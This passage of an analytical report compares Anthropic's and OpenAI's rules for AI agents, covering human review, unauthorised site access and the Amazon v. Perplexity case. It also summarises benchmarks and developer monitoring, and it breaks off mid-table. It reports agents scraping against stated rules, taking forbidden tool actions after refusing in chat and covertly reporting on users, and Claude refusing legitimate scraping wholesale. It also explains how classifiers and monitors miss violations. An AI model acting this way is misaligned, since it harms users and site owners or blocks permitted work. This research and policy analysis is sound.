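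The requirements also don't apply when the model follows a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". An agent could therefore reject every applicant who earns less than three times the rent, with nobody checking. Anthropic presumably reasons that a person chose the rule and a calculator could apply it. But working out a freelancer's income from a year of irregular bank statements takes judgement, so the exclusion may not cover such cases.

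OpenAI forbids automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Its list of sensitive areas, which isn't exhaustive, is similar to Anthropic's but adds critical infrastructure, product safety components, national security and law enforcement.

The newer wording suits agents better because it covers other actions as well as decisions. An agent that files an immigration form does not decide the applicant's status, but a wrong date on the form could still prevent the applicant from getting a visa.

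OpenAI doesn't say who the reviewer must be or how carefully they must check. Its rules include no general duty to tell people that AI was involved in a decision about them. A separate rule requires a licensed professional to be involved when someone offers others an AI tool for advice that legally needs a licence, such as medical advice.

### A flat and a heating grant

Suppose a letting company uses an AI agent to rank eighty applicants for one flat, approve the top one and reject the rest. If nobody reviews the ranking, the company breaks both developers' rules.

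Under Anthropic's rules, a member of staff couldn't just pick a tenant from the AI's top five, because the other seventy-five applicants would lose the flat through a ranking that nobody had checked for them. An experienced letting agent would have to be able to move someone up from the bottom of the list, and the company would have to tell all eighty applicants about the AI. Under OpenAI's rule, any employee could apparently do the review, and the company wouldn't have to tell applicants about the AI. But OpenAI separately bans classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits, which might rule out the ranking altogether, depending on what it is based on.

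Suppose a city uses an agent to decide applications for help with heating bills. Anthropic waives human review for certain decisions that are "wholly favorable to the individual", if the law permits. These are paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. The agent can award the full heating grant by itself, but a reduced grant, or one with conditions, still needs a reviewer. The exemption covers only human review, so the city should still tell claimants that it used AI. OpenAI has no such exemption, and its rule seems to require review even of a full grant.

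Anthropic's list of exemptions doesn't include approving a tenant, even though approval also benefits the applicant. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that giving a flat to one applicant means refusing the others, whereas giving one household a heating grant doesn't normally prevent another from getting one. Loans are also missing from the list, perhaps because an approved loan can ruin someone who can't repay it.

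The exemption speeds up help for people who clearly qualify. But if the agent grants the easy cases and sends the rest to staff, the staff soon learn that the agent didn't approve any of the files they receive, and they may assume from the start that something is wrong with each one. A mistaken grant can also hurt the claimant later if the city asks for the money back.

Human review doesn't make an unlawful decision lawful. If the letting company turns applicants away because of their religion, it breaks anti-discrimination law in many countries, as well as Anthropic's ban on discriminatory practices, even if someone reviewed the decision. By contrast, an unreviewed rejection based on accurate income figures may be legal in some places but still break the developer's rules. In the EU, data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, so the lack of review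 can itself be illegal there.

Discrimination is also hard for reviewers to notice. Someone who checks one application at a time may find each rejection reasonable, even if the agent rejects applicants with foreign surnames twice as often as others. Reviewers would need statistics on hundreds of decisions to find that pattern, and neither developer's human-review rule requires such statistics.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

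Both companies rely on people to overrule the AI when it is wrong. Experiments have found that people often go along with automated systems even when they are wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Being free to ignore the AI's recommendation didn't guarantee an independent decision. The result may overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, which made following the AI an easy way to break a tie, and the participants had no real job to fill.

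Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%. All were qualified for the task and would have met Anthropic's standard for a reviewer. The study was small, and the researchers first showed the radiologists a series of correct suggestions, which may have built up their trust, but an AI that is usually right would have the same effect.

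Human review can still be useful. A reviewer can call an applicant about a missing document, and someone who must answer for a decision has a reason to check it carefully. The design of the review also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which may be why companies are slow to adopt them.

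Anthropic requires a "meaningful" review, which points in this direction, but it doesn't specify that the reviewer should see the file before the recommendation, or how long a review should take. OpenAI asks only for human review. A clerk who approves three hundred rankings in an afternoon could therefore satisfy OpenAI's wording, and the letting company could argue that he satisfies Anthropic's too.

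Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Green also argues that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to the reviewer. Anthropic's rule is open to this objection, since it holds the reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the result. Green proposes that agencies show that human oversight works before they adopt a system that depends on it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks its customers for such evidence.

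## Access to websites, accounts and content without permission

An agent that ranks job applicants or collects someone's posts needs data that is often on another company's website or behind a login. Developers seem to have written most of their access rules with hackers in mind, who have nobody's permission. An agent usually has its user's permission, but the website's owner may have refused.

### What the policies forbid

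Anthropic's section on computer intrusion forbids exploiting weaknesses in a system, gaining access "through technical attacks or social engineering" (tricking people into letting you in) and bypassing security controls such as login systems. When it specifies whose authorisation would make such work acceptable, it names the system owner. Criminals who have Claude break into a company's network clearly breach these rules. A woman who gives Claude the password to her own account at an online shop probably doesn't, even if the shop forbids agents, because freely handing over a password is neither a technical attack nor a trick.

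Anthropic's examples for agents also ban entering or changing "another person's account using their stored credentials without authorization". Stored credentials are the passwords and login sessions that a browser keeps. If a couple share a laptop, the husband can ask an agent to look through his wife's email, and the agent can open it because the browser is already logged in. The explicit ban is helpful because this task doesn't look like hacking. Anthropic doesn't say whose authorisation is needed, but it is presumably the wife's rather than the email company's.

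Anthropic also tells users, in its clauses on fraud, not to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If this covers every breach of a site's terms, a customer who uses Claude on a shopping site that forbids agents breaks Anthropic's policy too, even where no law forbids it. The policy would then require users to follow every website's terms, most of which neither they nor Anthropic have read. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only getting round terms by some trick, such as opening a second account after a ban. The clause's position among the rules on fraud supports the narrower reading, but the wording allows either.

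Anthropic forbids infringing anyone's intellectual property and collecting "confidential or proprietary data" without permission. American copyright can protect a product review but not a price, so an agent that copies ten thousand prices from a shop probably doesn't infringe any intellectual property. But Anthropic doesn't define "proprietary", and the shop may well consider its full price list proprietary.

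OpenAI forbids the "breach of another's system or property", including attempts to infringe intellectual property. Its usage policies don't mention other platforms' terms. Under OpenAI's service terms, anyone who gives an agent an account or a payment method must have permission to use it, and third parties' terms may also apply to purchases. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) forbids bypassing rate limits and other restrictions, but only on OpenAI's own services. It also forbids "concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions". Read literally, that would bar an agent from posing as a human shopper, but OpenAI lists the rule alongside phishing and fake reviews, so it probably meant to protect people from being fooled, not websites.

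OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit businesses from using its services in any way that violates a third party's rights, which could include a website's contractual right to have its terms obeyed. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* prohibit companies that build apps for its services from accessing other companies' technology "in any unauthorized manner".

A recruiter who gives an agent her password to a professional network that forbids scraping satisfies OpenAI's rule about accounts, because the account is hers. But if Anthropic's clause about other platforms' terms is read broadly, she breaches it as soon as Claude starts copying profiles. Anthropic's section on intrusion refers to the system owner, but neither company says whose permission counts when an account holder gives an agent access and the site's owner doesn't. American courts have disagreed on the same question for years.

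### Permission in American hacking law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a company that sues must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had, and thereby obtained information from a "protected" computer, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet. The company must also show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

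In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant hadn't broken the CFAA when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the cases by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that a person exceeds authorised access by entering off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. On that test, a shopper who breaks a shop's terms inside her own account probably doesn't exceed authorised access, because she is allowed into the account.

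In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied similar reasoning to hiQ's scraping of public LinkedIn profiles. It held that scraping public data is not access without authorisation. hiQ eventually lost, though commentators often cite the case as a victory for scrapers. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

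*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the case closest to an AI agent's situation. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's social media accounts, and users voluntarily gave it their Facebook passwords. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop, but it carried on. According to Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords, and that continuing after such a letter is unauthorised access.

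### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in Comet's user-agent string, a line of text that websites use to recognise visiting software. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

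On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). Jones Day interpreted the decision as extending the *Power Ventures* principle to AI agents in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

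The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, and three of its judges vacated it on 4 August 2026. The CFAA applies only to someone who accesses a computer, and the judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's. They did not decide whose permission counts.

That conclusion depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer, where it requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, and the browser then makes the next request to Amazon. On the evidence the judges had, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person who gained access was the user. The California claim failed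 for the same reason, even though that state's statute defines access more broadly.

Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the Assistant's actions because Perplexity's servers direct them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon's argument seems stronger than the ruling suggests, because choosing which product to open involves much more control than filling in a form. The judges held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entry to Amazon's computers, and did not decide which comparison was better. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

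*Power Ventures* remains good law. The judges distinguished it because the court in 2016 had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. Some AI agents run in a browser on the developer's servers, so their developers are in a weaker position than Perplexity. Two agents could buy the same kettle for the same customer, and only one of their developers might be liable, depending on which computer sent the request. This distinction is odd, since neither the customer nor the shop has much reason to care where the browser runs.

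ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists what the ruling left undecided, including whether Perplexity acted without authorisation and whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. Chesney's answer on permission therefore no longer has force, and the appeals court has not given its own.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for reconsideration by the full court, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September, the latest reported step in the case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.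 If the disputed statement was about whether those servers contact Amazon's, the factual basis of the August ruling is in doubt. That ruling covered only the preliminary injunction, so Amazon could still win the case.

### What each barrier means

Site owners can refuse agents in several ways, which differ a great deal in legal force.

The weakest restriction is **robots.txt**, a file in which a site's operator asks automated visitors, often by name, to stay away from some or all of its pages. In August 2025 Amazon extended its file to cover agents or crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. A program can ignore the file, and experiments such as ScrapeBench test how agents treat such restrictions. Nobody agrees to anything by reading robots.txt, so it is hard to treat it as a contract.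 Nor is it a closed gate in the *Van Buren* sense, though it may help show that a visitor knew it was unwelcome. The file has more force in the EU, where copyright law generally lets companies mine public text for data unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way. That rule covers copying, so it wouldn't stop an agent from making a purchase.

Terms of service are a contract with whoever accepts them, and Amazon's customers accept its terms when they open an account. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that its ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through terms for its users. The $500,000 judgment against hiQ shows that breaking such terms can be expensive. But breaking a contract is not normally a crime, and the shopper is the person most clearly bound by Amazon's terms. Amazon could close her account or sue her, but suing its own customers would be an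 unattractive option.

A site that wants to hold the developer liable needs another legal argument. Ropes & Gray mention unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property (here, servers). McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thinks Perplexity may still be at legal risk. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a software maker. As Goldman understands the facts, ticket brokers operated RMG's software themselves, much as shoppers operate Comet.

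The law is stricter about access to content behind a login than to public pages. *hiQ* protects scrapers from the CFAA when they collect pages that need no login. When a login is required, the legality of access depends largely on who logs in and how. A user may log in with her own password, but under *Power Ventures* she can't necessarily pass her permission on to a company that logs in for her. Someone who has an agent open a fake account to get in is in a worse position under both developers' rules, which forbid impersonation or deceit as well as intrusion.

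An agent that bypasses a paywall for a user who hasn't paid acts without the site's permission, and the user has no right of access to pass on to it. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. That fits a paywall better than hacking law does, although it is debatable whether a site "controls" access if it sends the whole article to every browser and merely covers it with a banner. Anthropic's ban on circumventing other services' guardrails would seem to apply either way. If the user does subscribe, an agent that reads an article to her takes nothing she hasn't paid for, but the publisher's terms may still forbid her to have the agent copy the archive.

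A **technical block** is the clearest sign that a site's owner does not want an agent there. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to. An agent that disguises itself to get past such a block probably breaches Anthropic's policy even on the narrow reading, because "circumvent" describes that sort of trick. Under the CFAA, evading a block may help to show that access was unauthorised, but Amazon's experience with Comet suggests that this would not help against a developer that did not itself access the site.

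### Should a site be able to turn an agent away?

Amazon says that applications which buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and scrapes account data. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

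The security argument is reasonable, because a shop that can't distinguish a customer's agent from a thief with her password will find it harder to protect her. Amazon also has commercial reasons for keeping other companies' agents out, since it sells advertising that an agent may ignore. It has also been testing its own feature that buys products from other companies' websites.

Perplexity wants an agent to have the same access as the person it works for. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents* quotes a blog post in which the company promised to fight for users' ability to use agents "to take control of their digital lives". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court, together with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others. If a shop could choose its customers' software, it might also be able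 to ban ad blockers, or the screen readers that blind people use. The comparison with delivery apps is also imperfect. A delivery app sells the restaurant's food to the public as a business, whereas an agent that buys a kettle for its user is more like a friend she sends to the shop, whom the shopkeeper may also turn away but rarely has any reason to.

Requiring agents to identify themselves is much easier to defend than letting sites exclude them. Identification places almost no burden on the user and helps a site investigate fraud or a sudden flood of traffic. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to exclude. If sites may refuse agents for any reason, honest developers lose customers to dishonest ones, which may be why Perplexity declined to label the Assistant. A rule that required agents to identify themselves, and let sites exclude them only for a good reason such as fraud or overload,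 would remove much of the incentive to hide. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as a good reason. Goldman expects site operators to claim more power than they need, but accepts that they need some to fend off attacks, and sees no easy answer.

If Anthropic's clause about other platforms' terms is read broadly, a user could lose her Claude account for sending an agent into an online shop that forbids agents, whichever computer made the request and whatever the shop's reason. Sites would then already have a protection that Amazon has so far failed to get from the courts. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the narrow reading, because an agent that had to avoid every site that forbids agents would be much less useful to paying customers.

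## Experiments on whether agents follow the rules

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six AI agents on sale in early 2026 to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. Five of the six went ahead on nearly every site.

### ScrapeBench

The researchers started with the 3,000 most visited websites in Google's Chrome data for February 2026. They removed adult sites, sites mainly in languages other than English, sites they couldn't reach from the United States, and sites that allow scraping only on certain conditions. That left 1,895 sites. They used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to read each site's terms of service and a simple program to read its robots.txt. A site counted as prohibiting scraping if either document did. The researchers checked 15% of the labels by hand and agreed with about 98% of those.

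Of the 1,626 sites with a ban, 1,024 have it only in their terms, 101 only in robots.txt and 501 in both. The other 269 sites have no explicit ban and are used to detect agents that refuse everything.

Each agent had a single tool, which fetched a web page, and could use it up to five times per site. An agent complied with a site's ban if it fetched no pages other than the terms and robots.txt. The researchers tried eight versions of the request. The table shows how often the agents complied on the 1,626 sites under four of them, along with results for people.

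| | Request alone | With links to the rules | With full rules and a legal warning | With an instruction to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
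| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

A reminder that most sites have rules about scraping made almost no difference. An explicit instruction to comply raised Claude's compliance to 40.1% and Gemini's to 26.8%. Pasting the text of both documents into the request helped most, and Claude, Gemini and GPT then all complied on more than 70% of the sites. Few users would do this. Imperial and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to require developers to build something similar into their instructions to the model.

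Agents often read the rules and scraped anyway. When given the links, GPT opened robots.txt every time and the terms on 82.8% of the sites, but complied on only 14.2%. In about 70% of the cases where agents gave a reason for going ahead, they cited permission in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. Checking only robots.txt is a bad method because most of these sites ban scraping only in their terms.

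Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures under that version. In three of the four worked examples that Imperial and colleagues print, the link meant for the terms led to another page. Microsoft's led to a page about recycling. Claude noticed this, reported that it couldn't check the real terms, and scraped the site.

When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that ban scraping, but it also refused on 98.5% of the sites that have no ban. It seems to have reacted to the wording of the request rather than to anything on the site, so its 99.7% is probably not the best result in the table. A user who wants a page scraped doesn't need to mention the rules, and when the request didn't mention them, Claude scraped nearly everything.

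For the human baseline, the researchers recruited 180 people in the United States and split them into six groups of 30. Three groups saw sites with a ban and three saw sites without one. Within each set, one group got no legal information, another got links to the rules, and the third got links plus a legal warning. Each person viewed 15 sites and decided for each whether to press a "scrape" button, which only displayed a saved copy of the page.

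Imperial and colleagues describe people's compliance as comparable to that of the agents, which is roughly true with the legal warning but not without it. People who got no legal information declined on 48.9% of the forbidden sites but also on 38.9% of the sites that have no ban, so they were more cautious than the agents but not very good at telling the two kinds of site apart. Claude, with the rules pasted into the request, declined on 83.6% of the forbidden sites and only 8.2% of the others. The participants also had a "do not scrape" button and no boss waiting for the data, which probably made them more careful than they would be at work.

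Fetching one landing page is about the mildest form of scraping, and the researchers counted a ban on copying a site's content as a ban on scraping. Many of these site owners would hardly object to a single visit. The results are therefore better evidence that agents don't attend to a site's rules than that they do much damage. The experiments also tested compliance with site owners' rules, which Anthropic's policy may or may not require its users to follow. Anthropic has since released newer models than those tested, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

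### A model that checks the agent

If agents don't follow rules by themselves, a second model could monitor them. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuardBench to measure how well that works. It contains 59,997 pairs, each with one rule and a record of what a web agent did.

The researchers began with 733 recordings of an agent using test websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They turned each recording into a list of steps, 9.3 on average, such as clicking a button to view an order. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two or three rules for each recording, and the researchers filtered these down to 2,195. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. The researchers then matched rules to recordings, which gave about 314,000 pairs. From these they picked a more balanced set, in which 42% of the pairs are violations.

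People labelled a sample of the pairs. An open-weight OpenAI model then labelled the rest in the same way and passed doubtful cases back to people. In a later check of 287 pairs, human reviewers agreed with 89.8% of the labels.

Wen and colleagues trained a small model, PolicyGuard-4B, on most of the pairs and tested it on 12,000 others. It was right 90.1% of the time and took 22.5 milliseconds per pair on a data-centre chip. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as accurate but took 1,238 milliseconds, a delay that would slow an agent down if the check ran before every click. A score much above 90% wouldn't mean much on this benchmark, because people disagree with about a tenth of the labels.

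The researchers tested seven ready-made safety classifiers from Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma families. The classifiers were right between 42% and 58% of the time, while answering "no violation" for every pair would be right about 58% of the time. These classifiers are designed to detect dangerous content, but a click on the wrong button can break a rule without its text containing anything dangerous.

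About 90% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors were missed violations. If the test pairs had the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, it missed roughly one violation in five. The researchers also let it block a live agent's actions before they took effect. It stopped 72% of the actions that would have broken a rule, and the share of tasks that the agent finished within the rules rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages are consistent with five and eight successes in 49 tasks, so the improvement may be only three tasks.

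Acceptable-use policies are harder to check than these rules. A record of clicks shows whether an agent confirmed a deletion, but Anthropic's rule on dossiers depends on intent, such as whether the user wants a file on a woman in order to harass her, which clicks don't reveal. The 90% figure is therefore probably closer to a best case than to what a developer could expect from its own policy.

### Requests to profile, harass and deceive

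Two benchmarks from 2024 are still common reference points for misuse. AIR-Bench takes its categories from laws and company policies but tests only written answers. AgentHarm gives agents simulated tools and harmful tasks but has no category devoted to surveillance, as Hussain and Vincent point out in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). Newer tests go further than both. *AgentHazard* (2026) uses tasks in which each step looks reasonable and the harm comes only from the sequence, and other researchers now test agents in real apps.

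Models' written answers are a poor guide to their actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched versions of the same harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools that could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. A program checked every use of a tool against 20 forbidden actions. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to a forbidden action once it had tools. The model with the lowest figure, Cohere's Command R 7B, seldom used its tools, but it broke a rule every time it used them on a harmful request.

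Safety reminders in the instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The two versions were worded somewhat differently, since the second named the tools. All five models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, and the gap may be smaller in better models.

**Harassment, fraud and fake reviews.** In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. They based the tasks on official accounts of real violations and gave the agents these tasks in plain language. Five agents then attempted 50 tasks on a real phone with real apps, while a person stopped each harmful final step, such as sending an abusive comment, just before it took effect.

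Zhipu's AutoGLM-Phone completed 48 of the 50 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43. GPT-5.4 completed 3 and refused 38 (76%), so a commercial agent can refuse most of these requests. GPT-5.4 refused more often after starting a task. When Sun and colleagues looked only at the first step, in a larger set of 1,381 tasks, it refused 37.9%.

Most commercial agents were better at spotting abuse than deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of the harassment tasks at the first step, but only 5.9% of the tasks that involved spreading false information. Insults are easier to spot because they appear in the instruction, while a fake review looks like any other review. Agents completed fewer of the tasks on fake reviews and mass reporting, but Sun and colleagues attribute this to complicated menus, which better agents will presumably be able to navigate.

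Some tasks in the set would not breach a developer's policy. About 12% of the original examples fall under "social polarization", a category that includes arguing against marriage and showing off wealth.

Numbers like these come from a fixed list of requests in a fixed setting. They are useful for comparing two models, or the same model before and after an update. They don't measure how often people make such requests, because the researchers wrote them, or what a developer's monitoring would catch. If an account asked for fifty frauds in a row, Google might suspend it after the third or never notice. The tests also miss some breaches that happen outside the agent, such as a missing human review.

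**Profiling.** In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to compile profiles of 30 consenting computer scientists, given only each person's name and affiliation. None of the five assistants they tested with web search on refused any request. Google's Deep Research product, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30. The same model refused only one of the 30 in an agent that the researchers had built, so a model that refuses a request in its developer's own app may not refuse it in a deployer's product.

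That agent found 96 facts per person on average, 93% of them correct, in about 21 minutes. With GPT-4o it found 70 in about five minutes. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15, all correct. Chen and colleagues put the cost at under three dollars per profile. Most people would be harder to profile than academics, who leave an unusually rich public record, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better at it. Several developers' policies lift the ban if the person consents, so a refusal wasn't strictly necessary here, but an agent given only a name can't determine whether the person has consented.

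**Surveillance.** Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent sent ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance and got substantive guidance on 33 of them (60%). They tested the ordinary chatbot, which gave advice but took no action. Some of the requests, such as one for facial recognition across several cameras, could also come from an engineer with a legitimate job. Hussain and Vincent stress that the possible requests are endless, so the 60% applies only to the requests they tested.

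An agent can also spy on its own user. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) presents over 300 scenarios in which the company that supplies an agent has it watch for certain behaviour and secretly report it. The researchers got almost every model to do so in more than 75% of cases. A determined deployer could achieve this rate, but it may be far higher than the rate under ordinary instructions. Some agents also reported the surveillance itself to government authorities.

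There is less evidence on manipulation. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) used 40 staged conversations about private relationships. Agents gave harmful help in 6 of the 20 conversations where the user was applying pressure, and in none of the 20 where the user was the target. With so few cases, the true rate for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

A benchmark's scoring can also differ from the policies. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an agent fails if it posts a fake news story from a user's document without checking the claims. The user may believe the story and not intend to deceive anyone, so an agent can fail this test without helping anyone break a rule on deception.

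Developers also run their own tests. Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5. Across all its tests of harmful requests, it found the model comparable to Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier, for instance by asking about the purpose of a task before starting it. On election integrity, Anthropic recorded fewer failed and borderline responses from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Comparisons with earlier models are useful to Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell from them whether any of these models refuses often enough.

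*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test for covert influence campaigns that Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. The model has to run a whole campaign on simulated social media, against moderators and people who push back. One scenario is an attempt to keep voters from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model with reduced safety training, so the test measures what the model could do for a propagandist if it didn't refuse, rather than whether it would refuse. A high score would be a reason to watch accounts closely even if the released model refused every such request in testing.

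## How developers detect violations and what they do about them

A refusal stops one request, but the user can reword it, split it into smaller requests or open a new account. Developers therefore also check traffic in real time and again after storing it, have staff investigate suspicious activity, and penalise account holders. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications, which it had once vetted individually, and switched to monitoring for violations using both software and manual review.

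### From refusal to investigation

Enforcement starts in training. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company uses human feedback and also trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles meant to teach it why some content is harmful. Trained refusals are inexpensive and require no stored data. But they can depend only on the information available to the model, and they may become less reliable as a session goes on, which matters for agents because their sessions are often much longer than chats. OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can degrade in longer interactions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

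Safeguard classifiers run alongside the main model. Anthropic's are themselves Claude models, each of which checks for one type of violation, and several can check the same conversation at once. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching software reduces an uploaded image to a short code and compares it with the codes of known child abuse images. This works well because people have already identified those images. Nobody can compile such a list of surveillance requests, since a stalker who wants a woman's address may use exactly the same words as a florist delivering to her.

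Some violations become visible only later. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a message can look harmless on its own even though a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. A developer can find patterns across conversations only if it has stored those conversations, which zero data retention rules out. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders. Such reports probably help little against covert surveillance, because targets rarely learn about it, let alone which model the person spying on them used.

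Staff can read only a tiny part of the stored traffic, and automated summaries reduce how much they need to read. Clio, an Anthropic tool, has Claude summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff see a description of each group instead of the conversations. Anthropic has also described a version for agents that operate a computer, in which a model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI developers disclose, calls Anthropic a leader in transparency about usage, partly because it published findings from a million conversations.

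Grouping similar activity is a good way to find five hundred accounts that all write similar hotel reviews, but it is less useful against one stalker, who doesn't form a group. A summary such as "the user researched a person's public profiles" would also fit a journalist or a landlord, so someone has to open the session to find out more.

At OpenAI, trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They then decide that the user broke a rule, that the case needs a closer look, or that it should be dismissed. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". But reviewers see only the log, and can't ask the person the user is researching whether she minds.

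### Why most flags are false

Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 breaks a rule, and that a classifier catches 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows the result for a million sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
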